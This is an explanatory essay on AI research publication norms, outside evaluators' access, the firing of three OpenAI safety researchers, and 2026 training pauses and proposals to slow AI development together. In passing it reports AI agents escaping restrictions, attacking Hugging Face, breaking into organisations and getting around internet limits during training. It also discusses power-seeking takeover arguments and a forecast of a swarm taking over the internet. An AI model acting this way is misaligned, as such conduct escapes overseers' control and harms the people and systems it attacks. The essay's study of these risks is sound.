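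Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, raise a similar problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They describe a dilemma:

1. If AGI is misaligned, it has goals its designers didn't intend. Power helps with almost any goal, so it may take control from humanity.
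2. If AGI is aligned, it does what its operators want. Some operators may want to dominate everyone else, and AGI would give them the means.

A would-be dictator couldn't rely on an AGI that ignored orders, so success at alignment makes this kind of misuse possible.

Critics of the first claim reply that moderate power serves most goals as well as extreme power, and that seizing control has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that developers have strong incentives to give AI open-ended goals, for which more power is always useful, and that the drawbacks of a takeover would be small for a vastly superior AI. Other critics expect AGI to act on competing habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it would still need to plan, and that training could favour power-seeking habits because they work. They consider the argument credible but say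 establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

They also regard the dilemma as a trade-off that developers can improve. In principle, some alignment methods need not make misuse easier, although many current ones plausibly do. To limit misuse, they recommend robustness, control methods and, above all, good governance. Robustness helps against a stranger who tries to talk a model into an attack, but not against the model's owner. It also makes the owner's rules harder for anyone else to escape, which worries Ball and Hackemann.

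Neither paper calls for stopping alignment research. Ball and Hackemann consider the research necessary to prevent serious harm, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misaligned AGI could be just as catastrophic as misuse. Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models, better audits and public education, and they ask researchers to consider how others could misuse their methods.

Each alignment paper could include a dual-use assessment. For example, the team that found the refusal units would state who could use them for censorship, what access and money they would need, and how users might notice. The assessment wouldn't stop a determined government, but auditors would know what to look for. Authors might also treat it as a formality, since they have little reason to dwell on the dangers of their own work.

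### When secrecy hides bad results

Companies can have respectable safety or competitive reasons to keep a result private, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is acting on those reasons or avoiding embarrassment. Researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had also become reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

Suppose a company has 100 safety results, 20 of them unfavourable. It withholds all 20, along with 20 favourable ones because they would help attackers. Half of its unpublished results are unfavourable, compared with a fifth of all its results. If it had withheld a quarter of each kind, a fifth of the unpublished results would be unfavourable too. Readers who see only the published results can't tell which policy the company follows, so an honest company needs an independent reviewer to look at what it withholds.

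OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly argues that outside assessors help confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Evaluators may not control their own reports either. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

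### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring how AI thinks. Balesni had been urging companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning.

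In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their breach of trust went beyond what they had acknowledged. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had been looking for the source of The Information's story about Astra's design. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of passing on the secret. They asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him and found that some messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for this purpose, but a spokeswoman said its use wasn't the only reason for the firings.

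The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing, that it told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and says he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't a problem.

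The three said in their open letter that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contacts with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable.

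OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, and they can't use messages that no longer exist to clear themselves. The company may have had good grounds to fire them, but it may also have enforced its rules more strictly because of what they were saying. An independent reviewer with access to the investigation could check what the policy said at the time and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it.

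Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know what is allowed. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help a company show that an employee had broken them.

### What outside evaluators may see

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence days later. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from unnamed sources, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the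 full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have barred evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. That rule would make it harder to produce studies such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the agreement gives METR the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators still need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR had seen confidential material before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report.

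Anthropic won't show METR its model architectures because it considers the risk of a leak too high. This is a serious gap because an architecture can determine how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read, as the dispute over Astra showed. METR might find that Anthropic's monitoring had become less effective but be unable to tell whether a new design was the cause.

OpenAI's agreements have led to more redactions. For the Hugging Face investigation, it first offered two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But they also acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted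 the report. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company even if it never asks them to.

A separate three-week pilot in July and August had stricter terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

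On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Information the company can withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
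| **Conversations with staff** | Staff should share information outside the excluded categories | Mainly with people OpenAI has approved |
| **Redactions** | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from published office gossip, but it gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that revealed its broken promise of computing power in 2024.

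Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers said these terms fell well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for choosing which staff assessors may interview; the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary and useful, but noted that none has an evaluator check whether OpenAI follows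 its own safety practices.

### Rules for a single paper

Applied to the imaginary study of refusal units and idle units, the positions lead to these decisions:

| Position | Rule | Decision on the study |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Share safety techniques, and be careful with science that could tighten the race | Publish the refusal units and consider leaving out the idle ones |
| Shevlane and Dafoe | Publish if it helps defenders more than attackers | Publish if most exposed systems could adopt a defence |
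| OpenAI with GPT-2 | Release in stages and watch for misuse | Describe the finding now and identify the exact units later |
| MIRI | Keep results private unless release has a specific safety benefit | Wait until a developer could use the finding to repair its safeguards |
| Partnership on AI | Discuss possible harms in the paper | Publish with a section on how people could remove refusals |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Limit the first readers if the capabilities potential is high | Show the idle units to a few trusted people first |
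| Anthropic | Publish safety research but generally not capabilities research | Publish the refusal units only |
| Google DeepMind, as reported | Delay papers with strategic value | Hold back the idle units for six months |
| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung | Weigh the reduction in misalignment against the increase in misuse | Favour uses of the finding that don't give operators more power |
| Ball and Hackemann | Consider who could use the method for control | Publish with an assessment of how censors could use the refusal units |
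| Critics of company secrecy | Let someone independent see whatever the authors withhold | Give an outside reviewer the full study and let the reviewer report what is missing |

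## Norms for training and deploying models

A company that publishes nothing can still speed up a race by training a stronger model or selling one, because rivals will try to match it. Developers have therefore proposed norms for when to train, when to release and when to stop, and they tried several in 2026.

### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic warns that powerful AI is dangerous and builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. The case for doing both has three premises:

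1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded people build it.
2. Safety research needs the strongest models.
3. A careful leader can shape its rivals' habits and the rules for everyone.

If all three are true, the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders than with careful people staying out.

Amodei (2026) assumes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many organisations can build powerful AI. Critics object that every company that joins a race because it is happening anyway gives the others another reason to compete. Events since 2022 support both sides. Anthropic kept its first Claude model private that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT regardless. But the newsletter writer Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier by autumn 2026, and one of them was Anthropic. Powerful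 AI would probably have been developed without Anthropic, but it might have taken longer.

The claim that safety research needs the strongest models has become more plausible as models have improved. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that safety researchers can leave stronger models to others fits the history of human feedback, which began with Atari games. But nobody could have used the models of 2022 to study how hundreds of agents coordinate an attack.

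Safety researchers who need strong models don't necessarily need to build them first, though. METR investigated OpenAI's agents without training a frontier model, although it depended on OpenAI for access. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and their needs are no longer much of a reason to build stronger models soon.

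Amodei calls the influence of a careful leader a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate.

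Rivals have copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its promise to admit outside evaluators, but Anthropic has relaxed its own standards. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old rule.

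Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. To justify leading, Anthropic therefore has to show that the extra influence it gains by leading outweighs the extra acceleration it causes, and nobody has measured either.

### From staying behind to setting the pace

Anthropic's early restraint went further than its current policy. In spring 2022, it kept the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up a chance to be first in a huge market. This probably had little effect on the race, since ChatGPT started the rush a few months later. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating capabilities.

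In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Some people in the AI safety community felt betrayed. They said Anthropic's leaders had privately given them the impression that the company wouldn't release a model that advanced the frontier. Others replied that Anthropic had never published such a promise, and that being thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities doesn't rule out demonstrating them. Both accounts may be true. A company can win over recruits and donors with private assurances without publishing a promise it could be held to.

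Anthropic no longer tries to stay behind. Amodei now writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

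### What each norm does to rivals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The table illustrates this problem with invented payoffs for one of two rival companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
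| **Company continues** | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. An agreement can change this if the expected penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose the chance of getting caught is *q* and the fine is *F*. A company that cheats while its rival pauses expects 4 − *qF* instead of 3, so it keeps the agreement if *qF* is more than 1. With a fine of 2, the chance of getting caught has to be above 50%.

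A release threshold keeps a model off the market until it passes certain tests. The company loses sales but can keep using the model and training the next one, so it loses little technical ground. If every developer has to meet the same threshold, the one with the best safeguards can sell first, which gives all of them a reason to improve their safeguards. If each company sets its own, the company with the least demanding threshold can sell first. Governments can take away that advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 that summer and split it into restricted tiers, because officials found that its capabilities resembled those of the models Anthropic had just had to suspend.

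Limited access is cheaper for the company, because approved customers still pay, though rivals can sell to everyone it turns away. Limited access also keeps a dangerous ability away from most attackers until somebody releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

A training pause gives up more, because it delays the next model. If a company is three months ahead and stops for six weeks while its rival continues, it loses half its lead. The rival might relax once it has caught up, or it might speed up because it sees a chance to win. Small experiments that continue during the pause can make up some of the lost time.

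Under a common limit, all developers stop at the same level of capability, so stopping no longer means losing the market to a rival. But developers who are behind can keep going until they reach the limit, so the leader gives up the most. Companies may also rush to reach the limit and compete on whatever it doesn't measure.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, both times after its agents had escaped their restrictions. According to Amodei, no such escape prompted Anthropic's largest pause.

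| | What stopped | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Training resumed, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| **Anthropic, summer** | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
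| **OpenAI, September** | Other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | No end date announced | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Still in force at the beginning of December |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its broader development. OpenAI gave the dates in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause began after an agent in training got around internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume once it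 was confident in additional safeguards. Since GPT-6.2 Astra was produced by further training, at least some work must have restarted within about seven weeks.

Anthropic has used its delay to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the figure doesn't show how many were serious. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

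In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training begins. Anthropic's 26 October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The critic accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share listing.

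Anthropic has held back products too. Amodei wrote in October that it had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. In November he added that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of another. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the delays "costly", but notes that Anthropic had continued to update Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors liked the pause, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

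Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. The rule is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. If all capabilities research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can continue working with the previous model. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and for now Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Outsiders would struggle to check the distinction between safety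 and capabilities research, as Gan noted about computing power.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing therefore required little of the companies, but the number of signatures is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI development is widespread among their staff.

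Amodei went further on 12 September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months if it were more capable. A columnist in Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. Amodei proposed three steps:

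1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), another columnist considers that commitment credible because it costs money and requires giving up confidentiality, but points out that the other two steps would also bind competitors.

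On 30 November Amodei added principles for a federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Officials could block any of these steps if a model didn't meet safety standards that rise with its capability. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas Anthropic's October draft bill would have replaced several kinds of state rule.

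Pachocki proposed a way to measure the limit. In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November, he recommended tracking how well a model predicts text before any later training. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

If a model gives two right tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its score is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04, and lower scores are better. OpenAI published scores for its own models on a sample of its internal code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each score into a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

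| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| **A later model** | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| **The next range** | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that they won't exceed until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects the current method to get worse, and thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

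He concedes that companies use different data, that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that the measure misses gains made outside pre-training. The last problem is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years, including its reasoning models. However, Pachocki said that the limits should also use other measurements.

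International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI gave up some advantage by publishing its scores, because they show rivals where it stands, but the limit itself places no burden on OpenAI until others agree to it. Microsoft then published a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, measured on OpenAI's data. Anthropic hadn't published a comparable figure when Mowshowitz wrote, and he thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when restrictions after its share listing end.

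### Antitrust, verification and China

An agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly looks like a cartel. Holland & Knight explains that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Lawfare suggests that Congress could exempt cooperation on safety, as it already exempts sharing information about cyberattacks. Alternatively, the government could set the limits itself, so companies wouldn't need to agree on them.

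A cartel could be legal and still do harm. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that expensive rules would stifle new companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning. Amodei also says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. His proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most startups but not a well-funded challenger that is catching up.

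Verification is harder. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can even measure the frontier. Evaluators inside a company could check its training records and, if one existed, its score on a common measure. That may work among American companies, but China has no comparable arrangement with foreign evaluators.

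One objection to a slowdown is that China might overtake the United States. Amodei estimates that China is generally six to 12 months behind, and he wants to preserve that lead with controls on chip exports. A six-week pause would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. Repeated waits of 60 to 90 days could use up all of it within a few model generations, if they delayed American progress by their full length and Chinese companies didn't slow down.

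Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, that modest rules such as outside audits would add very little cost, perhaps another 1%. He adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to stop as well. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race in which, in one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Avoiding this outcome requires the laggard to become more afraid of a catastrophe, which restricting its chips doesn't achieve. On this view, telling Beijing about dangerous incidents might help more than export controls on chips.

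Neither government had agreed to slow down by the end of November. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel can't enforce a limit, but both sides would need some way to share evidence before they could agree on one.

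### Why withholding a release is not enough

A company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell may still use it. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these more powerful models can be released safely. Some people want the companies to keep future frontier models internal, while others want them to stop training new ones.

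These accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models. But several earlier incidents involved models that customers couldn't use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during that test, and that Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they broke into three organisations. Alan Chan of GovAI concluded that companies' published evaluations may not represent how they use their models internally.

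Withholding a model from customers stops them from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from escaping its restrictions or thieves from stealing it. Suppose a model tries to break into another system once in every 100,000 tasks. If a company refuses to sell the model but gives it a million research tasks a week, the model will still make about ten attempts a week.

Internal use can also speed up the race, because the model can help the company build its successor and rivals may learn how capable it is even without a release. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A competitor that hears of such a result has a reason to train an equally strong model. Keeping the best models inside a few companies would also give those companies abilities that nobody else has.

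Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Requirements that apply only to release would not cover internal use, whereas Amodei's proposed law would let officials stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. Until such a law exists, each company decides for itself when a model is safe enough for its staff to use.
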